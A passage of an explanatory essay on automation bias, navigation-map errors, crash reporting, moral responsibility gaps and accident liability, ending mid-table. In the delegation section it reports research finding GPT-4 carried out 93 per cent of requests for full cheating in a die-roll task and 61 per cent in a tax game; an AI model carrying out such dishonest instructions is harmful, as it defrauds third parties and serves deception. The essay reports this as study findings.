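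Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer to agree with it in 67 of 560 assessments. The change introduced an error in 38 cases, about 7 per cent of all assessments, and corrected one in the other 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

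These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people accept wrong advice. But the experts in the tumour study had an advantage over most drivers, because they made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. A driver could do the same by looking at a map and guessing the route before she asks the system for one.

Being more suspicious of automated advice does not necessarily help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was wrong a quarter of the time. People overrode it in 30.5 per cent of trials, but about two thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. Richer displays did not help people tell good advice from bad. People overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice with one display and 35.4 per cent with another, but with the first they also overrode more of the correct advice (about 32 per cent,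 compared with 23).

People can also be sure that they have checked enough when they haven't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. Some of its programs had a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal, and participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who caught the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. A proper check therefore uses up some of the time that delegating saves, and if it takes nearly as long as the task itself, delegating saves little.

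A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. When the tests exposed a defect in one task, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next. If a correct program came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a driver who ends up at a locked gate will check her next route carefully and then go back to trusting the software.

Noticing an error isn't always enough either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the errors and with 10 per cent of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings 21 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17 per cent when it was right.

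### What happens to an unused skill

People who follow a navigation display remember less of the route. Heft, Schwimmer and Edmunds (2021), in *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, had 21 students drive through a virtual city while wearing a headset. Ten followed a simulated GPS display. The other eleven instead followed directions that an experimenter gave just before each turn. Ten minutes later, everyone drove the same route without help. The GPS group made the right choice at 71 per cent of the intersections and the others at 84 per cent, or about five mistakes instead of three on a route with 18 or 19 intersections. The difference is 1.81 standard deviations, which is very large, although an estimate from 21 people is imprecise.

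Neither group had to find its own way at first, so the experiment compares a screen with a voice. It suggests that looking at the screen distracted people from the streets. However, Heft and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Gardony and colleagues in which people who had used spoken directions were worse at pointing to places out of sight, drawing a map and recalling landmarks. Holly Taylor, a psychologist who worked with Gardony, told Tufts Now that the aid helped people get around only very early on, and people without it soon did just as well. But, as Heft and colleagues point out, everyone had seen the area from above beforehand, which may have made the aid less useful.

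These experiments tested how well people remember a place soon after using an aid there. They do not show whether years of using navigation software weaken a person's general sense of direction. A survey might find that heavy users have a worse sense of direction, but that could be because people who easily get lost have more reason to use the software. A long experiment that randomly assigned some drivers to give up their navigation software would provide better evidence.

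Some evidence from medicine suggests that routine use of AI can affect performance without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics began using AI to point out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. But this was an observational study without random assignment, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. It also cannot show whether doctors had lost skill or were making less effort because they had come to expect help.

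### Checks that do not need constant attention

People are bad at constant watching, so software could alert them only when there is a particular reason for doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a version of this with 72 physicians, who assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light contributed more to the improvement.

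Navigation software could similarly mark stretches where its data are old or contradictory, such as the track to the mountain hut, and warn the driver before she leaves the paved road. But this works only if the data show signs of being unreliable. The software would not mark a bridge that an inspector approved last month, even if it fell yesterday. Drivers will also ignore warnings that are usually wrong. If the software warned drivers on one trip in 100 but only one in 10,000 was dangerous, at least 99 per cent of the warnings would be false alarms.

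A map company can also check its data against vehicle traces, the position records sent by phones and cars. If 40 vehicles a day normally cross a bridge at random times, a day without a crossing is almost certainly not due to chance. Several vehicles turning round at the same spot would be even better evidence. But if one vehicle crosses every three days on average, nine days without a crossing would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Traces can also reveal that a road is wrongly marked as closed, if some drivers use it anyway. Traces would not have revealed the restrictions on Berlin's cycle streets, and they cannot show that a bridge is about to collapse while cars still cross it safely.

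Driverless taxis can send questions to remote staff, who may recognise a situation that the software does not. But if staff look only when a car requests help, they will miss cases where the software is wrong without signalling uncertainty. They also need time to understand a situation they have not watched develop, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. The car therefore has to be able to wait safely, and the San Francisco power cut showed that this is difficult when many cars need help at once.

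In a sampling audit, someone checks a random selection of map entries or decisions, which can reveal errors that produced no warning or complaint. Finding no mistakes in 3,000 random links suggests an error rate below about one in a thousand. But if one of a map's 600,000 bridges has collapsed, a random sample of 3,000 bridges has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. Audits can therefore measure how often a map is wrong, but they are unlikely to find a particular error unless the auditor concentrates on places where an error could kill someone.

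An auditor can also test the people who check the map by planting errors for them to find, as *EduPanel* did. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the failure rate of a working system, because operators would stop trusting it. The planted errors therefore belong in a separate test copy that drivers never use.

On quiet roads, several of these checks fail together, because there are few traces and a random audit is unlikely to include the road. A warning that the data are old may be the only check left, so it is worth having even if it is often unnecessary.

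### From an error report to a repair

A driver who reaches the missing bridge in daylight and turns round should be able to report it from the app in a few seconds. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment made fewer corrections when each one took extra work, so the app should fill in the time and place and ask for as little else as possible. People who don't use the app also need a way to report errors, since the first to know may be a farmer beside the river. Road authorities need a direct contact who can change the map, which Wiesbaden's officials evidently lacked when Google showed the A3 as closed.

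The company then has to decide whether the report is true. It can look at traces and recent images, compare the report with official records, or phone the road authority. A second report helps only if it is independent of the first, which it is not if both drivers are relying on the same social media post.

Some reports will be mistaken, and others will be deliberately false. A resident might report a closure to keep traffic off her street. The company can give more weight to people whose earlier reports were accurate, limit how many reports one account can file, and remove closures that nobody reconfirms. But if it always waits for a second report, it will ignore the first true report of a collapsed bridge, and a second may not come for weeks.

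The company should require more proof when a mistake would do more harm. If it wrongly closes a quiet road and delays 40 drivers a day by ten minutes each, they lose less than seven hours in total. If it wrongly closes a motorway, the same delay for 50,000 drivers adds up to more than 8,000 hours. It should therefore act on the first plausible report for the quiet road and check afterwards, but check first for the motorway, where checking usually takes only minutes because there are so many traces.

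After the company corrects its database and updates the planner's shortcuts, the correction must still reach every device. A phone that gets its routes from the company's servers will receive it with its next request. But a driver already on the way may still have the old route, another may be using a map she downloaded for a trip without a signal, and a car's built-in system may wait months for an update. Other companies may also have bought the same data. The company should record why it removed the bridge, because the bridge may reappear if someone there later imports an old map. The company should also tell the road authority, so that it can put up a barrier to protect drivers whose maps are still wrong.

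### Software recalls and crash reports

When the fault is in a vehicle rather than a map, US law imposes duties on the manufacturer. A recall is a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect or do not meet a safety standard, and the manufacturer must provide a free remedy. If the remedy is a software update, the owner may not have to take the car anywhere.

This makes installation fast, but a company still has to find the fault. Waymo installed its school-bus fix within 12 days, but 71 days had passed between the faulty release and the decision on a fix. Trying new software on a few cars first would limit the harm from a bad release, but rare faults would take longer to appear. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 vehicle-days would appear about every three days in a fleet of 3,067 cars, but only about every 100 days in a trial group of 100 cars.

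A regulator that collects crash reports may notice a pattern that a company has missed or does not want to discuss. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the duty applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash led, for instance, to a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag deployment. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* also lists crashes involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Because of the 30-second window, a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact.

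The government announced the third amended version of the order on 24 April 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In its supporting statement on OMB.report, NHTSA describes the changes as a way to reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information. The advocacy organisation Consumer Reports was glad the order survived, but objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version dropped some reports and did little about crashes that companies fail to report.

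The order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule in November 2025. In May 2026, however, the agency was still relying on the order, and its web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, presented it as a current requirement. That month, the agency also sought approval to reinstate the collection of reports for three years, with modifications, in a notice titled *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The public could comment until 25 June.

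The order covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report that its cars drove past school buses without hitting anyone. It also doesn't cover navigation software in ordinary cars. If a driver follows her phone's directions into a river, the order doesn't require the map company to tell NHTSA, even if the same error could send other drivers there.

### Three hundred days or seven

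Suppose navigation software sends 40 vehicles a day to a missing bridge, and one driver in 5,000 fails to stop. The expected number of crashes is 40 ÷ 5,000, or 0.008 a day. If the company takes 300 days to correct the map, the expected number is 2.4 and the chance of at least one crash is about 91 per cent. If it takes 7 days, the expected number is 0.056 and the chance is about 5 per cent.

To achieve the same result over 300 days through greater care alone, drivers would have to be about 43 times as careful, with only one in 214,000 failing to stop. The experiments on monitoring suggest this is unlikely. A barrier at the bridge could also achieve that result, but someone would still have to find out that the bridge was gone.

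Reports from the drivers who do stop could allow a quick correction. In 300 days, nearly 12,000 of them would turn round at the gap. If only one in 100 filed a report, the first would arrive after two and a half days on average, and about 120 would arrive in 300 days. So if the error lasts that long, it's probably because reporting is too difficult or the company isn't acting on the reports.

With these numbers, the expected number of crashes before the first report is 1/5,000 ÷ 1/100, or 0.02, however busy the road is, because more traffic makes both crashes and reports happen sooner. But after the first report, each day of delay adds 0.008 expected crashes on this road, and ten times as many on a road with ten times the traffic. A company with a backlog of reports should therefore deal first with the errors that endanger the most people. On a road with one vehicle a day, the first report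 would take 100 days on average, so the best way to help there is to make drivers more likely to report.

These crashes would all happen at the same place because the drivers share a map. People who choose their own routes make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of choosing a dangerous road. On average one of them does, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. Now suppose they all use the same map, which has a one in 1,000 chance of sending them down a dangerous road. The average is still one driver, but if the map is wrong, all 1,000 take the dangerous road. A good average record is therefore less reassuring for shared software than for separate human decisions.

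A shared error is easier to correct than 1,000 different mistakes, because one change to the map can protect everybody. But drivers will find it harder to discover by asking one another. If a driver has doubts about the bridge and asks someone at a petrol station, who checks the same app, that person will confirm that the road is open. She would do better to ask someone who lives near the river.

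## Judging who is morally responsible for an error

Suppose a flood destroys a bridge on 1 March, and a farmer tells the county the next day. The county issues a closure notice but puts up no barrier. The company that supplies the map data receives the notice on 10 March and leaves it in a queue. A software developer uses this data in its route planner. On the night of 1 May, a driver following the planner's route goes into the river at a normal speed, and her passenger drowns. The driver, the developer, the data supplier and the county all helped cause his death, but that doesn't mean they all deserve blame.

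### Control and knowledge

Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. The knowledge requirement is usually met if the person could reasonably have found out the facts, because ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known them.

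The driver controlled the car, but she didn't know that the bridge was gone. The road was dark and had no barrier, so she had no particular reason to suspect it and is probably not to blame. She would be to blame if she had driven round a barrier, or if she had been reading a message when the gap came into view.

The developer controls how the planner chooses routes, whether it shows the age of its data and whether drivers can report errors. The developer knew nothing about this bridge, but it knew that bridges sometimes collapse and that its data would miss some collapses. This general knowledge makes the developer blameworthy if drivers had no way to report the gap or if nobody read their reports, but it doesn't make the developer blameworthy for every wrong route.

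The case against the data supplier is stronger, because it had the notice for 52 days and could have removed the bridge from its map in minutes. The county had known for 60 days, and a barrier would have stopped drivers whatever map they were using. Both organisations can be seriously at fault for the same death, and blaming one doesn't reduce the other's blame, even though a court has to divide a fixed sum of damages.

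Suppose instead that the bridge fell an hour before the crash and had passed a proper inspection the previous month. Nobody knew or could reasonably have found out in time, so nobody is to blame. Matthias gives a similar example in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society treats this as an accident and shares the cost.

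### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias thinks machines that learn will make such cases much more common. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by describing in the manual what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Likewise, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

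His argument that learning machines upset this arrangement has five premises:

1. As programming methods advance, programmers lose control of the finished product, because they no longer know exactly what it contains and cannot check it for errors.
2. The machine's behaviour depends increasingly on what it encounters in use, and less on its original program.
3. To adapt to changing surroundings, a machine has to keep learning while it works, so it will also make mistakes while it works.
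4. In a growing number of situations, nobody can supervise the machine, either because it has information that the operator lacks or because it works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, since simpler ones could not do the same jobs.

He concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for what these machines do, and that the resulting gap in responsibility must be addressed in both morality and law. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this particular delay, even if it could prove that average waiting times would eventually fall to a minimum.

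The argument is weakest on statistical knowledge. Matthias says that a figure such as "97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly" is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will go wrong. If a manufacturer knows that its lift will sometimes strand people and gives them no button to call for help, it can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know who would be stranded. The third premise is also less general than it looks, since a company can stop a system from learning before release and then test it.

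In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and does so deliberately, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. And if the system really makes its own choices, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer accepted some risk, as when firing artillery that may miss, but the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer.

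*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's conclusion that an army could still insist on blaming the officer, but only by sometimes holding him entirely responsible for actions he didn't control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because he believes a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death. His argument is conditional, since he leaves open how autonomous any machine is. Matthias considers giving up learning machines unrealistic.

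### Whether the gap reaches a route planner

A conventional route planner does not fit Matthias's first three premises. He accepts that people can inspect and correct a program that stores its knowledge as explicit rules and facts. A developer can trace each step of Dijkstra's algorithm and find the link that represents the missing bridge. But Matthias also lists car navigation computers among the machines that nobody can supervise, because they have more information than the driver. Sparrow points out that a fighter pilot who makes the final decision may still rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot should be held responsible for the attack. A driver who steers the car herself but follows the planner's route is in much the same position.

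A planner's developer knows its rules but not whether all its data are true. This ignorance is easier to remedy than the kind Matthias describes. Anyone who goes to the river can see that the bridge is gone, but nobody can read the reason for a neural network's mistake directly from its millions of weights. Still, nobody can look at every bridge every day, so an organisation has to decide how often to inspect and whom to notify, and people can blame it if it decides badly. Some of the planner's accidents may still be nobody's fault, but careful inspection and reporting will make them rarer. If the planner also uses a trained model to predict travel times, its delays may be as hard to explain as those of Matthias's lift.

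### Replies to the argument

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps from people who accept that it does, only some of whom are worried. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is among the doubters. He rejects the assumption that technology has created a gap, which is shared by pessimists, who want to cut back or halt the use of AI, and optimists, who hope to bridge the gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

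Doubters can point out that a new technology creates a responsibility gap only if it involves people in causing harm in a way that ordinary ideas of responsibility don't cover, or prevents them from knowing what they need to know. Neither happens in the bridge case. The supplier's queue of notices is like a letter that a clerk leaves unread, and people have long had to decide who is to blame for that. The bridge case may even have too many responsible parties rather than too few, which makes it easy for each to blame the others.

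Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, traces responsibility to the people who set a machine's goals, even if the machine chooses its own sub-goals. She imagines software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear. The designers chose to err on that side to encourage people to seek help, so they may have to answer for the results, along with the doctors who thought the software suitable for this patient. Similarly, a developer who tells a planner to minimise travel time is responsible for that goal. But even when people carefully set a good goal, the machine may choose a bad means that they could not have foreseen. Popa's argument therefore identifies whom to question, but it doesn't prove that they did anything wrong.

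Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. Road navigation has no equivalent, because the county can't give orders to the map company and neither can give orders to the driver. The county and the company would have to agree in advance who does what, for example that the county reports closures within a day and the company acts on those reports within a day of receiving them.

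In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when choices are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important. Suppose a flood leaves two villages sharing one road out, and software decides which village leaves first. If someone in the other village dies, it might be a relief that no official had to make that choice and live with it. But officials still chose the software and the rule it follows, so they have not escaped the decision entirely. The unread closure notice did not involve a tragic choice, since someone could have read it without sacrificing anything important.

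Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI leaves gaps in responsibility but doubts that blame is worth protecting. She reviews several accounts of blame's purpose, such as discouraging wrongdoing, making people more sensitive to moral reasons, and demanding that they show each other proper regard. She thinks societies can pursue the important goals without making people suffer on the grounds that they deserve it. This is persuasive about preventing the next crash, since a supplier can clear its queue of notices whether or not anyone resents it. It is less persuasive about the passenger's family, who may want an explanation and an apology even if nobody is punished. Sparrow says the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know why those people died and who was responsible.

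### Blaming the nearest person

Even if somebody deserves blame, it may fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, blaming the human operator protects the system's reputation.

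The person nearest the error is easy to blame because her action came last and is easy to see. In the bridge case, a newspaper can report that the driver drove into a river, but finding the notice in the supplier's queue would take an investigation. A company may also have assigned someone to watch for errors that she had no realistic chance of catching, since people monitor reliable systems poorly.

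George McGee, the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla*, fits the description less well, because he could have left his phone on the floor. The jury also held Tesla partly responsible, so the blame did not all fall on the nearest person. To tell whether someone is in a moral crumple zone, it helps to ask what she could have done differently with the information and time she had. The driver on the dark road could have done very little, except perhaps drive more slowly.

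### Meaningful human control

One way to prevent both responsibility gaps and misplaced blame is to design the whole arrangement so that the right people have control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for this in 2018. Their theory of meaningful human control developed from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics noticed that a person can be present without being able to influence anything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) sets out and criticises the two conditions.

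Under the tracking condition, a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". A self-driving car should take account of its passenger's wish to get home for a football match, but also of her safety and the traffic laws. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates her moral responsibility for its behaviour. A company can't satisfy this condition simply by naming someone. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Besides being designated as responsible, the safety driver would have needed the right training and a practical way to act on that responsibility.

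In this theory, a "system" includes the machine, the traffic environment, and the surrounding legal and political arrangements. In the bridge case, the planner, the supplier's queue and the county's roads formed one system, and for 60 days it did not respond to the fact that there was no bridge. It therefore failed the tracking condition, although the algorithm worked correctly. It would also fail the tracing condition if no official knew that a closure notice could sit unread for weeks.

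Kozlovski objects that relevant reasons do not always settle what a system should do. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal in value either. Routes can be similarly hard to compare. One may save each driver three minutes but send traffic past fifty homes, and there is no obvious unit for comparing the drivers' time with the residents' quiet.

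One proposed solution is to rank reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour and to let more distant reasons, such as general safety, override immediate ones. For example, a car might let a driver steer because she wants to, but take back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Kozlovski replies that giving each reason a value would require a unit of measurement that may not exist. This objection is weaker if the designers only put reasons in order, because an order doesn't require a common unit. But the designers still need a basis for that order, and putting safety above a driver's wish to steer doesn't settle whether drivers' time comes above residents' quiet.

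The objection also affects tracing. Kozlovski describes a meal planner that recommends a banana rather than a pear because bananas are creamy. When the user asks whether creaminess is better than sweetness, its only answer is that creaminess is a reason to choose the banana. Similarly, a navigation app's explanation that it chose a route because it was the fastest doesn't show why speed should outweigh quiet, so someone at the company has to be able to defend putting speed first.

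This kind of uncertainty usually does not make it harder to assign blame for an error. If two routes are both acceptable, nobody does wrong by choosing either. Kozlovski himself suggests that to decide whether to blame someone, it may be enough to know that a decision did not rest on clearly bad reasons. Sending drivers to a bridge that doesn't exist is an error under any reasonable weighing of their time against residents' quiet.

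### How much checking a user owes

A driver who relies on navigation software still owes some care to herself and to other people, but it would be absurd for her to verify every turn. Gillett and Heersmink (2019) argue in *How navigation systems transform epistemic virtues* that relying on GPS can weaken five qualities that make someone good at acquiring knowledge: memory, perception, attention, intellectual autonomy and intellectual carefulness. With a paper map, a traveller has to match the map to what she sees and to her own idea of the area. GPS does this for her, so she may have few other ways to find her route when it fails.

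They recommend what the philosopher Richard Menary calls cognitive diligence, which lies between checking obsessively and not checking at all. How much to check depends on the journey. On an unfamiliar trip, a driver can reasonably rely more on the device, but should keep assessing its suggestions. On regular trips near home, she should learn the way well enough to judge them herself.

This is sensible, but it leaves open how much checking is enough. It helps to compare the time a check takes with the chance that it will reveal something important. If one trip in 10,000 contains a dangerous error and a check takes a minute, a driver will spend about 167 hours checking for each dangerous error on her routes, which is too much to ask. But if one trip in ten on the track to the mountain hut fails, a five-minute phone call before each trip takes only 50 minutes per failure. A driver who leaves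 passengers stranded there overnight because she couldn't be bothered to call is at fault. A driver should also check whenever she has a specific reason for doubt, such as a sign that contradicts the screen, and she should always watch the road, since that takes almost no extra effort.

The duty may begin before the journey, because some checks require skill. Gillett and Heersmink recount a case from Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, in which a GPS user led a rescue party through a blizzard. The route was too straight, and only an Inuit elder's knowledge of the area kept the party out of terrain that could have killed them. A driver on a city street can recognise a barrier without training, but someone who takes others across sea ice should have this kind of knowledge or travel with a person who does.

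Gillett and Heersmink also want companies to redesign the devices, because relying only on users to change their habits would burden them unreasonably. They cite a pilot study of 58 people in which directions that included details about landmarks helped participants later find their way around a virtual city without the device. They also cite the design researcher Donald Norman's view that tools should make errors visible and easy to fix. If a company designs an app that hides the age of its data, it makes checking harder for the user, so it has a weaker case for blaming her when she misses an error.

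### Instructions that leave the means open

The way a user states a goal can also make her responsible for the means a system chooses. Someone who tells a planner to get her across town as fast as possible may suspect that it will use a street reserved for bicycles, but she never has to say so. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether such vagueness makes people more willing to cheat.

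In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw the results of ten die rolls in private. They received one cent for each point reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate to a machine by writing a rule for what to report after each possible roll, choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, was the same except that people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method was available.

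| How the person reported | Share who were honest in both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95 per cent |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75 per cent |
| Chose training examples | About 50 per cent |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15 per cent |

The second study's delegation figures cover only people who chose to delegate, so they could partly reflect what kind of person delegates. But in the first study the researchers assigned people to each method at random and got nearly the same results. The categories are not perfectly comparable, because moving the dial one notch away from accuracy counted as partial cheating, but the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported die rolls.

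In the third study, 390 participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI model. There was no evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more. By their own account, about 25 per cent of their instructions were dishonest, similar to the figure for explicit rules. So delegating to a machine does not always make people ask for more cheating, and the way they give instructions seems to matter a great deal.

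The agents differed more in how they handled dishonest instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 42 per cent, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. In a similar game about taxes, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The most effective safeguard was to explicitly forbid cheating in the particular task, but somebody would have to write such a prohibition for every task. Newer models may behave differently.

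These experiments weaken the excuse that the user's instruction was vague, though they don't settle who deserves blame. If people choose a vague instruction so that they can benefit from cheating without asking for it, the vagueness doesn't make them less responsible. But most drivers who ask for the fastest route have no such motive and would be surprised to learn that the route was illegal. A developer with accurate data on traffic restrictions can make illegal routes less common by having the planner obey those restrictions whatever the user asks for.

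### Responsibility for the structure

When a county opens a road, it in effect tells drivers that they can use it normally. A map company does something similar when it includes the road in a route. So it might seem that whoever vouches for a structure takes on responsibility for its defects.

The best argument for this claim is that vouching persuades other people to stop checking. Traffic would hardly move if drivers got out to inspect each bridge. In Matthias's account of manuals, which supports the claim, an operator is responsible as long as the machine behaves as the manufacturer described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. An open road with a speed limit sign also comes with an implied description, and a missing bridge clearly departs from it.

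Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager, Herbert, who rejects an applicant on the recommendation of software. The software is biased against Black women, but its accreditation gives Herbert good reason to trust it. On the analysis Kozlovski presents, Herbert is not directly to blame for the discrimination, and he can't explain it either. The natural next step is to ask whoever accredited the software what they tested.

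People can also accept responsibility for things they do not fully control. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for what autonomous military robots do. The head of a highway authority might agree to answer for every bridge on its network, including ones that fail without warning, so that a bereaved family would at least know whom to ask.

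However, accepting responsibility doesn't give anyone the knowledge they lacked. If a properly inspected bridge collapses an hour before a crash, the head of the authority can apologise and resign, but she hasn't done anything wrong. Gogoshin discusses the philosopher Elinor Mason, who thinks people can become responsible for some acts they do not fully control by voluntarily taking responsibility for them. But Mason does not consider this a duty, and she limits it to the person's own actions, which the collapse is not. She also thinks its value lies in personal relationships, and the official has probably never met the driver.

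It can also be unclear who has vouched for what. A county may have inherited a road it never chose to build, and a private landowner may never have invited the public to use his. Sparrow thinks that disclosing a weapon's limitations can shift responsibility to the people who deploy it. A map company that prints a general warning that its data could be wrong could use the same reasoning to shift responsibility to drivers. But an army can decide not to use the weapon, whereas a driver can't tell from a general warning which bridge to avoid. If she were warned that nobody had checked a particular track for three years, she could take another road.

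The claim is therefore too strong if "responsibility" means blame for every defect, but it is more plausible as a claim about duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes looking back to find who was at fault from looking ahead to decide what someone ought to do. Whoever vouches for a structure has a duty to inspect it at reasonable intervals, act on reports, warn people about known defects, and explain any failures. Blame is appropriate if they neglect these duties. In the original bridge case, the county neglected theirs by leaving the site open for 60 days, and the supplier by leaving the notice unread for 52 days.

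A party can take on these duties without owning any part of the road. Nobody responsible for the Broomway, the tidal path to Foulness Island, had told drivers that it was fit for cars. A map company that offers drivers such a path as a route is itself vouching for it, and should have reason to believe that a car can get across.

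## Dividing liability so that each party has reason to take care

A county with a duty to inspect its bridges may still put off the work, because it pays for the inspections while other people are hurt if a bridge fails. Liability for those injuries gives the county a financial reason to inspect. Economists who study accident law therefore consider how a rule affects people's behavior before an accident, as well as whether it compensates the injured. Preventing accidents and compensating victims can conflict, since a driver who expects full compensation has less financial reason to be careful.

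### When a precaution is due

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor after men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly. It hit a tanker, sprang a leak and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner should have had someone on board.

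Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss it would cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers call the Hand test, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented (B < PL). Hand applied the test to the injured party, the barge owner, who recovered everything for the collision, which an attendant on board could not have prevented, but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

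The formula does not specify what a court should assume about the other party's conduct. *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2005) gives an example with a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $100. The injurer could remove the risk for $60, and the victim could halve it for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent. But if the victim has already spent $40, the injurer's $60 would save only another $50, so a court that takes the victim's conduct as given will excuse the injurer. The total cost is then $90, the victim's $40 plus the remaining expected loss of $50, although the injurer could have removed the risk for $60. A court can avoid this by judging each party as if the other had acted efficiently.

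### Three precautions at one bridge

In the earlier example, a missing bridge stays on the map for 300 days, with 12,000 trips and 2.4 expected crashes. We can suppose each crash causes $5 million of harm. For $5,000, the county can put up a barrier that prevents 95 per cent of crashes. The developer, which here makes both the map and the route planner, can correct the map for $2,000, which cuts the exposure to 7 days and 280 trips. Drivers can halve the risk by taking extra care, which costs $1 a trip.

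| Precautions | Cost | Expected crashes | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2.4 | $12,000,000 | $12,000,000 |
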